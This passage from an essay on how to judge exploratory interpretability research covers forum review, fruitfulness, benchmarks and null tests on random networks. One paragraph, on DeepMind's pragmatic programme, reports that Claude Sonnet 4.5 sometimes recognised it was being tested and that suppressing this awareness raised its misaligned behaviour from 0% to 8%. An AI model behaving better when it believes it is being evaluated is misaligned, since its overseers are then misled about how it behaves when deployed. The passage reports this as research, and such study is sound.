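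The DeepMind team probably didn't write a full paper because doing so properly takes months, and a team that has decided to move on has little reason to take that time. Conference bias against negative results is a weaker explanation, since ICML accepted a very similar negative result that year. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder probes on many datasets and reported disappointing results. Two of the five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind post.

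The ICML paper also began as a forum post. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the results became "substantially more negative" between the first post and the paper. The researchers write there that promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever the team tried hard to find a good simple method for comparison. Someone who read only the first post would have been too optimistic about autoencoders.

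The DeepMind post did well by the forum's standards. A moderator curated it and praised its negative results and the team's care in stating how much their views had changed. Those are reasonable grounds for recommending a post, but the moderator did not claim to have checked the experiment.

### Three volunteers try peer review

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret tried to find out what proper peer review of forum posts would look like. Adam Shimi asked for posts to review in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021). He thought good reviews could improve research, give it some prestige and help readers find their way around the field. The three were volunteers with no official role, and they planned to review many posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually write guidelines for an official process.

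John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of alignment, replied that much of the forum's work is exploratory and readers should tolerate half-formed ideas, but that authors should also be able to say when they are confident and want people to try to refute them. He offered five of his own posts for this kind of scrutiny. Conferences apply the same scrutiny to every submission, whether or not its author thinks it is ready.

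The first two reviews took until June, and neither was about interpretability. One covered Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which imagines a trillion times more computing power to argue about when advanced AI might arrive. The volunteers wrote that the post's relevance depended mostly on whether anyone could obtain that much power soon. Kokotajlo thanked them but objected, in the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, that his post did not assume anyone could and that he didn't believe it himself. An organiser of LessWrong's yearly review later agreed that the description was unfair.

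The second review, by Jérémy Perret, examined Abram Demski's research agenda on teaching AI systems to follow norms when no feedback is fully reliable. Perret summarised the agenda, checked whether its examples fitted its theory and compared it with related proposals. He argued that language was an awkward main example because there is no single correct way to use it. He also thought a technical section at the end belonged in a separate post and that Demski should have explained why the problem mattered for safety.

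These reviews are thoughtful and probably more detailed than a typical conference review, but three people needed almost four months to produce two of them, and one misread a central assumption. Because the review was public, Kokotajlo could correct the mistake where readers would see it. Someone asked whether it was fair to review authors publicly without their permission. The volunteers defended public reviews but agreed that they should at least notify authors beforehand. Five years later, the Alignment Forum still has no official peer review. Judging from this project, that may be because careful reviewing is slow and nobody was paying for it.

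### How many posts get checked

In 2026 the organisers of a new journal for alignment research complained that only the most popular informal work reliably gets deep expert review. The available figures fit this, though they cover only a handful of posts. More than 70 later posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, the latest from July 2026. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, the Alignment Forum's list of DeepMind's posts, shows three comments on the full version of the team's first update and none on the summary. That count may leave out comments on LessWrong. Still, the team is one of the best known in the field, and an unknown author could hardly expect more comments on similar technical results.

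Several authors who answered Shimi's call had also received less feedback than they wanted. Charlie Steiner had never received any on one of his posts, Gordon Worley thought people had barely engaged with the method in his, and Kokotajlo wanted more comments on the post about computing power. People who volunteer posts for review are more likely than others to feel neglected. Counting the comments that address methods or evidence in a random sample of interpretability posts would be much more informative.

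Kokotajlo also suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma, since finding mistakes is especially important in work that many people like. This is a good use of scarce reviewers, but it would leave neglected posts unreviewed. The yearly review had a similar bias. Its organiser noticed that "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" was getting a disproportionate share of the reviewing.

Commenters can discuss a post at length without testing its evidence. When a member posted about *Zoom In* on the Alignment Forum in 2020, commenters mostly debated whether understanding 95% of a network would be enough to make it safe, rather than whether the curve detectors were real. One experienced researcher later predicted that an expanded yearly review would have the same problem, because commenters often lack the machine learning knowledge to judge details. The researcher gave authors feedback in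 private and estimated that publishing it would take about ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to strangers.

Karma reflects reasonably well how interesting a post is, but it is a poor guide to whether the post is correct. The journal's organisers also point out that experts get no credit for reviewing forum posts, because universities regard this kind of review as informal.

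### Outsiders and academics

Forums are still the easiest way for someone without a research job to enter the field. In a LessWrong discussion of a possible alignment journal, one independent researcher said the gap between forum writing and an accepted machine learning paper was too large to cross alone. Another participant noted that doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning to write such papers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did not need an institution to introduce a method that universities now teach.

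Forum authors can also miss work by academics. In their 2024 essay *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses refer to a particular community that developed alongside older interpretability research in natural language processing, and to the field as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the confusion over the word reflects a real divide between that community and the natural language processing researchers.

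Forum readers found the overlooked BERT paper, a small example of the work authors can miss because of the divide between the two literatures. Another commenter on the same post brought up experiments on how BERT-like models partly forget a word and later recover it. By 2025 the divide mattered less for work on sparse autoencoders, since some of the same people were writing forum posts and ICML papers about them. It probably still matters for authors who know only one of the literatures, and they can't be sure that anyone who knows the other will read their forum post.

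## Judging worth: conceptual fruitfulness against novelty and benchmark gains

Critics say that conference reviewers look for a new method or a better score, while forum readers vote for whatever interests them. An exploratory result can be worth publishing even if it does badly by all of these standards. Philosophers of science have discussed another standard, fruitfulness, the degree to which a new idea leads to further findings, measurements or questions. Fruitfulness suits exploratory work better than novelty or benchmark gains do, but reviewers have to judge it before the further findings exist, and they can easily confuse it with popularity.

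Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five characteristics of a good theory. It agrees with observations (accuracy), fits with other accepted theories (consistency), reaches well beyond the facts it was designed to explain (scope), and brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected (simplicity). It also reveals new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships (fruitfulness). Kuhn admitted that fruitfulness was less standard than the others, but thought it especially important in scientists' actual decisions.

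Kuhn didn't think the list could settle disputes mechanically, because scientists may reasonably apply each item differently and the items can conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so a rule that new work must beat the best existing score would have excluded it. It also contradicted the physics of the time. Kuhn wrote that Copernicus's work might have been forgotten if Kepler and others had not had other reasons to prefer it.

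### A compass needle near a wire

Kuhn was writing about scientists who choose between theories, but interpretability researchers often have no theories to choose between. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, discusses a closer case. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current affects a magnet. Researchers across Europe repeated the experiment easily but could hardly describe what they saw. They were used to thinking of forces as attraction and repulsion, and the compass needle's motion seemed to be neither. Describing the positions of the battery, wire and needle in one trial often took half a page, and the description applied only to that trial.

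Steinle classes much of the work that followed as exploratory experimentation. It was systematic, but no theory directed it. Steinle's earlier paper *Entering New Fields* (1997) describes such experiments as typical of periods when researchers have no theory, or even no suitable concepts. They can't test a hypothesis because they lack reliable language to state one, so they must first find the concepts. Anthropic's researchers were in a somewhat similar position in 2023, when they admitted that they did not really know what a "feature" was.

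What followed Ørsted's discovery should also make reviewers modest. In Paris, André-Marie Ampère worked out his basic concepts within about three weeks, explaining the effects by attraction and repulsion at a distance between tiny elements of current. A year later in London, Michael Faraday began to develop quite different concepts, in which lines of force act only where they touch something. Scientists admired Faraday's experiments, but most of those who knew his concepts found them nearly unintelligible until James Clerk Maxwell began to give them a mathematical form in the late 1850s. Expert reviewers in 1840 would therefore probably have accepted Faraday's results but asked him to remove the lines of force.

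Steinle adds that this kind of work tends not to show in published papers. Researchers write up a discovery using concepts they lacked when they started. Reviewers who see only the finished paper can easily underestimate a new concept, because it now looks like the obvious way to describe the data.

### Promise and proven success

In *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness*, Ivani (2018) reviews how philosophers have tried to make Kuhn's idea of fruitfulness more precise. Ernan McMullin separated proven fertility, a research programme's record of growing and overcoming difficulties, from untested fertility, its potential to do so in future. He thought only proven fertility was a sign of truth. Daniel Nolan argued that proven fertility is just the successful prediction of new facts, and that untested fertility is the chance that a later version of the theory will be better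 than the present one.

This is a problem for judging papers by their fruitfulness, because a reviewer can see only untested fruitfulness. But these objections are mainly about whether to believe a theory. According to Ivani, Hugh Lacey held that fruitfulness matters more for entertaining a theory provisionally than for accepting it. Publishing a paper is closer to entertaining its ideas provisionally, because an editor is deciding whether other researchers should spend time on them and can do that without believing them.

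In *Fruitfulness* (2024), Chris Haufe asks how scientists can have good reasons to take up an approach that hasn't achieved much yet, which he calls the puzzle of promise. As Schindler and Duerr (2025) explain in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, his answer is that a promising idea defines a family of problems that scientists can expect to solve. Newton's treatment of elliptical orbits, for example, could be extended to orbits in the shape of any conic section, such as a parabola. Haufe thinks that scientists value solvable problems above truth and can recognise a suitable approach more or less at once.

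Schindler and Duerr object that Haufe says little about what makes a problem solvable. They think early successes give scientists ordinary grounds to expect more, and that Haufe plays this down. In a more favourable review, *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, Kuehn (2026) makes the related point that people who look for solvable problems presumably want the solutions. The critics are right on this point, and their view is also more useful to reviewers because early successes can be checked, unlike a feeling of promise.

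In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers could not predict which accepted papers other researchers would cite most. Citations are a crude measure of fruitfulness, but fruitfulness itself is even harder to measure, so it would be odd to build a reviewing system that relies on reviewers to predict it.

### Questions a reviewer could answer

Ivani proposes judging a research programme by its tools, meaning its research questions and its usual ways of generating hypotheses. Ivani's example is a school of evolutionary psychology whose members credit it with many discoveries. Its standard question is what a trait, such as jealousy, evolved to do. Ivani draws on the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who objected that this question allows only answers that name a function, even though some traits are by-products of others. The school's ways of generating hypotheses have a similar fault, because researchers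 either start from a trait and imagine what problem it solved for our ancestors, or start from a problem and imagine a trait that would have solved it.

Ivani concludes that the evolutionary psychology programme is very creative but that these tools limit its fruitfulness. Members of the school reply that they do consider by-products, and Ivani accepts that someone would have to check their papers to find out how often. Whoever is right, a research programme can produce many hypotheses without making progress.

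A reviewer could adapt this approach by asking four questions about what a paper already contains:

- Does the concept let researchers distinguish cases that they used to lump together?
- Does it let them measure something they could not measure before?
- Does it raise a question that people outside the authors' group could start working on now?
- Could their work end with the answer that the concept doesn't apply?

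The last question is there because of Lloyd's objection. None of the four questions requires the reviewer to guess how many people will take up the idea.

The high-low frequency detectors, neurons that fire when one side of an image is finely textured and the other is blurry, do quite well on these questions. The finding separates them from ordinary edge detectors, and anyone can check whether another network has them. They do less well on measurement, since researchers could already record how strongly a neuron fired. A modest observation can therefore pass without a general theory behind it. A vague theory about how all networks work would probably fail the last two questions.

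### Superposition in 2022 and since

Superposition, the proposal that a network stores more features than it has neurons, is a good test case because we know much of what happened next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) would have been harder to defend by the usual standards than by the four questions. It improved no benchmark score, and a strict reviewer could have questioned its novelty, since Arora and colleagues had already mentioned the basic idea.

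| Question | What a reviewer could see in 2022 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes cases? | Yes. A toy network that drops a feature differs from one that stores it with some interference | Also useful in a real network, where Gorton found curve detectors spread over several neurons |
| New measurement? | Partly. The authors could measure each feature's share of a dimension, but only when they knew the features | Researchers can extract many readable features, but nobody has an agreed count of the true ones |
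| Question for others? | Yes. How can we recover the features of a real network? | Several groups have worked on it, with mixed results |
| Could the answer be no? | Yes in toy networks, unclear in real ones | Still unclear in real ones |

These answers would have justified publishing the paper in 2022 as a promising idea about tiny networks, but not believing that large language models work the same way.

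Gorton's finding is the best example of what the concept of superposition added. Someone who studied only single neurons might have concluded that the network was worse at detecting curves at the angles where detectors seemed to be missing. Superposition gave Gorton reason to look for the missing detectors in combinations of neurons. Gorton found them there, although the search could have failed.

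Other evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic's team did not find the clear sign of true features it had hoped for, and Google DeepMind's team got better results from a simple probe than from autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most autoencoder designs missed the great majority of the features in artificial data.

These last results count against autoencoders more than against superposition. If an autoencoder misses features that its testers put into the data, its failure to find features in a real network is weak evidence that they are absent. But its successes also become less convincing, and because much of the evidence for superposition in real networks comes from autoencoders, the results weaken the support for superposition without refuting it.

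Lloyd's objection also applies here. Someone who asks "Which features are in superposition in this layer?" has already assumed that the layer consists of separate features. If the results are unreadable, the researcher can blame the autoencoder and train a larger one. "How does this layer represent the angle of a curve?" is a safer question, because the answer need not be a list of features.

### What benchmarks catch

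The best argument for benchmarks is that researchers are easily impressed. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features with examples, and many are readable and some are striking. A person who browses them for an hour will probably conclude that the method works. Sparse autoencoders looked much less effective on three benchmarks published in 2025.

In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model to compare methods for detecting a concept in a language model's activations and for steering the model to include the concept in its answers. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest, subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For steering, no method beat asking for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

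*SAEBench*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, tests more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Designers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how few features they needed to do so. Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements on such measures did not reliably make autoencoders more useful. One design scored slightly worse than others on the usual measures but was much better at separating different concepts. Its inventors would have had trouble showing this advantage with the usual measures alone.

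The third is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used it for an open competition with two tracks. The workshop's *Shared Task* (2025) sets out the rules.

In the circuit track, a method has to find the parts of a model that carry out a known task. Entrants either give every part or connection an importance score or submit circuits of nine sizes, from at most 0.1% of the model's connections to at most 50%. The test disables everything outside the circuit, then scores how well the circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model. Researchers had often confused the two. If the full model prefers the right answer by a margin of 2 and a circuit prefers it by a margin of 3, the circuit performs the task better than the model but describes the model less accurately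 than a circuit with a margin of 2 would.

In the other track, a method has to find where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers prepare pairs of inputs that differ only in that variable. They then change what the method identified as the variable inside the model and check whether the model's output changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained on such pairs did best, and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

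The competition's organisers ran the final tests on data that entrants could not see, and entrants could submit only twice a week. This addresses much of Herrmann and colleagues' complaint that inventors of methods choose comparisons that favour their own.

The results count against judging work by fruitfulness alone. Sparse autoencoders had led to many papers, tools and further questions, and researchers might have kept producing them for years without noticing that simpler methods did many of the same jobs better.

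Rankings can still depend heavily on the design of the test. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the performance measure and how the scores were combined. This is less of a worry for autoencoders, because three quite different benchmarks and DeepMind's own experiment all pointed in the same direction.

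### What a benchmark takes for granted

A benchmark needs a right answer, or at least a goal its makers can state beforehand. In the MIB track for variables, someone has to name the variable and write pairs of inputs around it before the track can compare methods. The track can then rank methods for finding that variable, but it can't reveal that the model also uses a variable nobody has thought of.

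Nobody could have designed a benchmark for superposition before the concept was proposed, so *Toy Models of Superposition*, which laid out the concept, could not have shown a gain on one. The benchmarks that rank sparse autoencoders depend on the same concept, because sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability as a way to recover features from superposition.

This doesn't excuse all exploratory papers from benchmarks, since many also recommend a method. Reviewers could choose how to check a claim based on what kind of claim it is. If authors claim that their method finds features better than older methods do, they should have to show it on a benchmark, provided that the benchmark's score measures what it is supposed to. If they claim that image networks contain a certain kind of neuron, a leaderboard can't test that, and reviewers should look at the evidence for the neuron. A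 paper that makes both kinds of claim, as *Towards Monosemanticity* more or less did, needs both checks.

### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and made practical usefulness its main standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making very advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today in place of the goal they care about. The post also advises starting with simple approaches, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new methods only if these fail.

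In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that sometimes recognised it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply on LessWrong, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to 8%. Nanda emphasised that this simple technique had worked better than complicated ones.

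The example is a good one because people who trusted the 0% would have been falsely reassured. The true rate may not be 8% either, since interfering with a model's activations could itself cause some bad behaviour. The experiment also relied on one of the speculative claims in *Zoom In*, that models represent properties as directions. Pragmatic researchers may therefore depend on concepts they would not have developed under their own rules.

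*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the programme but finds that the DeepMind team does not explain how researchers would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real goal. The team gives only a paragraph to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it. The missing explanation is a serious problem because the team wants to use proxy tasks to decide which research continues, but it doesn't make proxy tasks worse than having no test.

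A harsher reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and successful interventions because the intervention scores crowd out the understanding. Its example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. Users can't trace which part of the activations led to a description, and the description may be made up. The danger is real, since a score is easier to defend to a manager than an insight. But the failure of one kind of tool at both goals doesn't show that researchers can't achieve both, and Anthropic's experiment required at least some understanding of the direction it removed.

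DeepMind's team addressed researchers who share its goals, and called for more people to take the pragmatic approach "on the margin". It did not propose its standard as a rule for reviewers. As a rule for journals, the standard would be too narrow, because *Curve Detectors* and *Toy Models of Superposition* would both fail it. The field has not settled the matter. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme of their proposed ICML 2026 workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

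### Ideas that make predictions

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an ICML position paper, suggests a compromise in which reviewers judge a paper mainly by its idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, rather than by a benchmark score or a theorem. The idea must still predict a "signature", a pattern that researchers can look for in a modern model. Researchers would then design an experiment to detect that pattern and include a control case where it should be absent.

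Diaz-Rodriguez gives the example of a made-up study testing whether language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer, because of how the attention mechanism works. If so, the generated text should become more similar to the prompt as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens. A flat or falling trend would refute the idea. The control is a simple network without attention, which should not show the trend.

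Diaz-Rodriguez tells reviewers not to request larger models unless the claim is about larger models, and not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score. Following this advice would help many papers that reviewers now treat badly, especially those from small laboratories, which can often afford a targeted experiment but not a large one.

The made-up study also reveals a weakness. A longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so any competent language model should stay closer to it, whatever role attention plays. The simple network might fail to show the trend only because it is a poor model. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the worry that researchers may unconsciously design such tests to confirm an explanation they favour, but argues that explicit signatures and controls can make the tests as rigorous as benchmarks. That is true only if reviewers also check whether a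 rival explanation predicts the same signature.

The greater difficulty for exploratory work is that a bare observation has no signature. When researchers first noticed the high-low frequency detectors, they had found a pattern but did not have an idea that predicted it. Diaz-Rodriguez warns reviewers against accepting "vague or post hoc patterns" as sufficient evidence for an idea. The warning is sensible when authors offer the pattern as proof of a theory. But reviewers who apply it to every pattern found by looking would also reject those detectors and Ørsted's observation that an electric current deflects a compass needle.

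Diaz-Rodriguez does not seem to want this result, since the paper cites Steinle's work and says exploratory experiments should guide theory. But its three main examples all begin with a theoretical result or a training method rather than with someone noticing something odd inside a network.

Authors could often meet the standard later. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" could have proposed that the neurons it describes help to find the boundaries of objects, predicted that other image networks would have them, and then checked whether they did. This would make a stronger paper, provided that the prediction came before the new data. Otherwise the standard would only encourage authors to present observations as predictions. A better standard would let a paper report a reliable observation as an observation, and require a signature only when the paper offers an explanation.

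### Fashion and mistaken concepts

A paper's fruitfulness might partly reflect its author's fame. An idea from Anthropic gets attention partly because the company employs so many of the field's researchers. Much of the research that followed *Toy Models of Superposition* came from the team that wrote it and people who knew them.

The history of superposition offers a rough comparison. A comment on nostalgebraist's 2020 post about the logit lens proposed a similar idea, but little seems to have come of it. Two years later Anthropic published its version, and other researchers began working on it. Anthropic's fame was probably part of the reason, but its paper also had toy networks that anyone could train, a quantity to measure and a list of methods to try. The comment had none of these, so it would have done worse on the four questions even if the same person had written both.

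Haufe's theory makes this objection harder to answer. Schindler and Duerr report him saying that the aptness of an idea is largely a matter of agreement among practitioners. If so, a fashionable idea is apt almost by definition. Kuhn faced a similar charge from critics who said that he had reduced the choice of theories to "mob psychology". He replied that scientists share real criteria even though they apply them differently. His reply counters the claim that scientists have no shared standards, but it doesn't show that a particular community applies them well. A small community with one dominant employer deserves some suspicion.

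Reviewers can reduce the effect of fame by judging papers without the authors' names, though that hardly works for an article already on a company's website. Later, people who want to know whether a concept has been fruitful can ignore citations and count the results that would have surprised its supporters or came from groups with no connection to them. For example, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture tried to recover features from superposition before Anthropic had published any results of its own.

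A mistaken concept can also generate a lot of good work. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Kuhn points out that this theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory that replaced it could not. Physicists built successful research on both Ampère's and Faraday's concepts, which were incompatible, so fruitfulness doesn't prove that a concept is true.

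McMullin argued for a weaker connection, that a theory is probably at least roughly right if scientists can extend it to cover a difficulty without giving up its basic ideas. His example was Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which could not explain how hydrogen behaves in a strong magnetic field until physicists proposed that electrons have a property called spin. Ivani notes that Schindler disputes whether this example fits. Superposition has a mixed record by McMullin's standard. Gorton extended it naturally to the missing curve detectors, but when Anthropic's researchers extended it to attention heads, they soon doubted that it was the right description.

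A journal can still publish a fruitful concept that may be mistaken. Researchers had to work on phlogiston, and on the idea that heat is a fluid, to find out what was wrong with them. But editors should make clear what they have accepted. For example, a journal could publish *Toy Models of Superposition* as an idea worth pursuing, with good evidence from tiny networks, and leave open whether anything similar happens in Claude.

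## Judging reliability: metrics, visible structure, null tests and replication

A concept can be worth publishing even if it later turns out to be wrong, but only if the observations behind it are real. In confirmatory research, a pattern that researchers predicted in detail is unlikely to turn up by accident. Reviewers of exploratory work have no such prediction to rely on, but they can still trust a pattern if it is complicated enough to be an unlikely accident and couldn't have come from the data or the method instead of the network. Recent experiments on networks with random weights suggest that interpretability researchers have been too quick to assume that the patterns they find come from what a network has learned.

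### A precise measurement of the wrong thing

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn warn against relying on summary statistics in a young field. One of their examples is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look nothing alike when graphed.

Olah and Jermyn describe a common type of paper that defines a metric, claims that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measures the metric very carefully. The error bars on its graphs make the paper look rigorous, but its weak point is the claim that the metric tracks the property, and measuring the metric more carefully doesn't test that claim.

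Anthropic's team made this mistake itself. It tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, which used the mathematical function tanh to discourage them from activating too many features. The summary statistics looked promising, but the team later examined the features and realised that the statistics were misleading.

Researchers like single numbers partly because they are easy to defend, since presenting data in a standard format is recognisable as science even if the work is weak. Olah and Jermyn think relying on such numbers works in mature fields, where researchers have a short list of plausible hypotheses and can choose a measurement that distinguishes between them. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines would not have considered nuclear reactions, so no measurement chosen to compare the explanations on their list would have pointed to the right one.

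This is a good reason to look at examples as well as numbers, but a weaker reason to trust the examples, since Olah and Jermyn also say it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

### The signal of structure

Their main test for a qualitative result is the "signal of structure", a pattern in the observations that can't be an artefact of the measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test checks whether the data fit a chosen hypothesis better than chance would. Here the researcher had no hypothesis, but the pattern is too elaborate for chance to be a serious explanation.

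Olah and Jermyn's best example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A faulty lens can produce flares and distortions, but not rows of compartments. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them, the cells would still have been real. Olah and Jermyn make the same argument about the weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They think the pattern in these weights is too complex to be noise, even though people can argue about what it means.

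A result's reliability is also easier to judge when we know what the method does. A network's weights are the numbers it computes with, so a picture of them needs little further justification. An autoencoder's features are harder to interpret because they come from a second network, trained on the first one's activations.

Olah and Jermyn themselves give saliency maps as a counterexample. A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected a network's answer. Some of these maps look strikingly structured, but most of that structure comes from the photograph, so a researcher who sees the outline of a dog in one learns very little about the network.

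### How many accidents to expect

Chance is the easier of the two worries to calculate. Suppose a researcher inspects N units, such as neurons or features, and each has a probability p of looking patterned by accident. The expected number of false finds is N × p. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 units:

| Chance that a given unit looks patterned by accident | Expected false finds | Chance of at least one |
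|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If a pattern appears by chance in 1 in 1,000 neurons, a paper's three most striking neurons could easily be accidents, and a reviewer can't judge the paper without knowing how many neurons the author looked at. If the rate is one in a billion, it hardly matters that the author picked the best examples. Olah and Jermyn's argument about Hooke is right only for patterns that are this unlikely to appear by chance.

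How strongly a visible pattern counts as evidence depends on how often it would appear by chance, which researchers rarely know. Suppose a pattern consists of 30 weights, each of which must have the right sign, and each sign is as likely to be positive as negative. The chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. But if neighbouring weights tend to share a sign for some unrelated reason, so that the signs come in blocks of three, there are only ten independent choices. The chance is then 1 in 1,024, and we should expect about ten units in 10,000 to match the pattern by chance.

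A researcher who had no hypothesis might have been equally impressed by a spiral, a grid or a star, and this flexibility makes a chance finding more likely. If a thousand different patterns would have seemed worth reporting, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, the chance of finding at least one is about one in a million.

A researcher can also estimate the rate of accidental patterns by inspecting units from a random network. If they find no patterns in 10,000 units, the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300 (with 95% confidence), which still allows for three false finds in the next 10,000. Inspection can therefore show that accidents are fairly rare, but nobody can inspect enough units to show that the rate is one in a billion. Showing that requires an argument for why the parts of the pattern would not line up by chance.

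None of this rules out artefacts. Repeating an experiment helps rule out chance results, but a method that copies the outline of a dog from the photograph will do so every time.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A null test applies a method where there is nothing to find, to check whether it still produces a finding. In the classic interpretability example, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of networks and then examined their saliency maps. Some maps still looked plausible, even though randomising the weights had erased what the networks had learned.

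Comparing a model with a random network doesn't reveal every kind of illusion. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that neurons in the language model BERT can appear to represent one simple concept when they actually encode something more complicated, partly because any collection of text covers only a small part of what people can write. A reviewer would catch this by asking for examples from a different collection.

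*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, as in the table above.

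The paper's first experiment is designed to repeat this mistake, using a version of BERT with random weights. It searches the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews for components that correlate with whether a review is positive. Several pass the usual 5% significance threshold. This isn't very surprising, because one comparison in 20 should pass by chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove such results.

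The paper's later experiments are more worrying because a correction doesn't help. For each task, the researchers trained linear probes on a normal network and on 100 random ones to predict properties of a text.

- **Positive and negative reviews.** Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.
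- **Locations of places.** The researchers used another language model, Pythia-160m, and randomised everything except its embeddings, the numbers with which it first represents each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly. By the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

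Even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so a probe can often learn which words indicate a good review. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence of what the network learned in training. A null test can also support a finding, as in the experiment on locations. The model does learn something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain, although a researcher who compared it only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

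The researchers kept the embeddings in that experiment because they wanted to know what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have answered a different question, so authors need to explain which parts they randomised and why.

### Readable features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the readable features from sparse autoencoders, which can seem like strong evidence, show that a network has learned anything.

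They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. They took 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Another language model read examples that activated a feature, described what they had in common, and then used the description to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. If the judgements are accurate, the feature gets a high score for interpretability.

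In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The test itself worked, because a control scored close to chance. In the control, a word got different random numbers each time it appeared, so the features had no information about the text to pick up.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has the kind of structure autoencoders detect, because most words are rare, and that a random network may preserve this structure. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The usual score did not reflect this difference because a description like "fires for the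 word 'Tuesday'" is very easy to write and check.

This supports Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics, but it should also make people more careful about visible structure. The features were structured, but much of that structure may have come from the text, as the dog in the saliency map came from the photograph.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders learn something from trained models, and they discuss evidence for it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models got larger. Passing a null test on a small model may therefore give false reassurance about a large one.

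### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the language model intact and prevents part of the autoencoder from learning freely. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder gives each feature a direction to add to the reconstructed activations. The researchers trained versions with fixed random encoders, with fixed random decoders, and with decoders that had to stay close to their random starting point.

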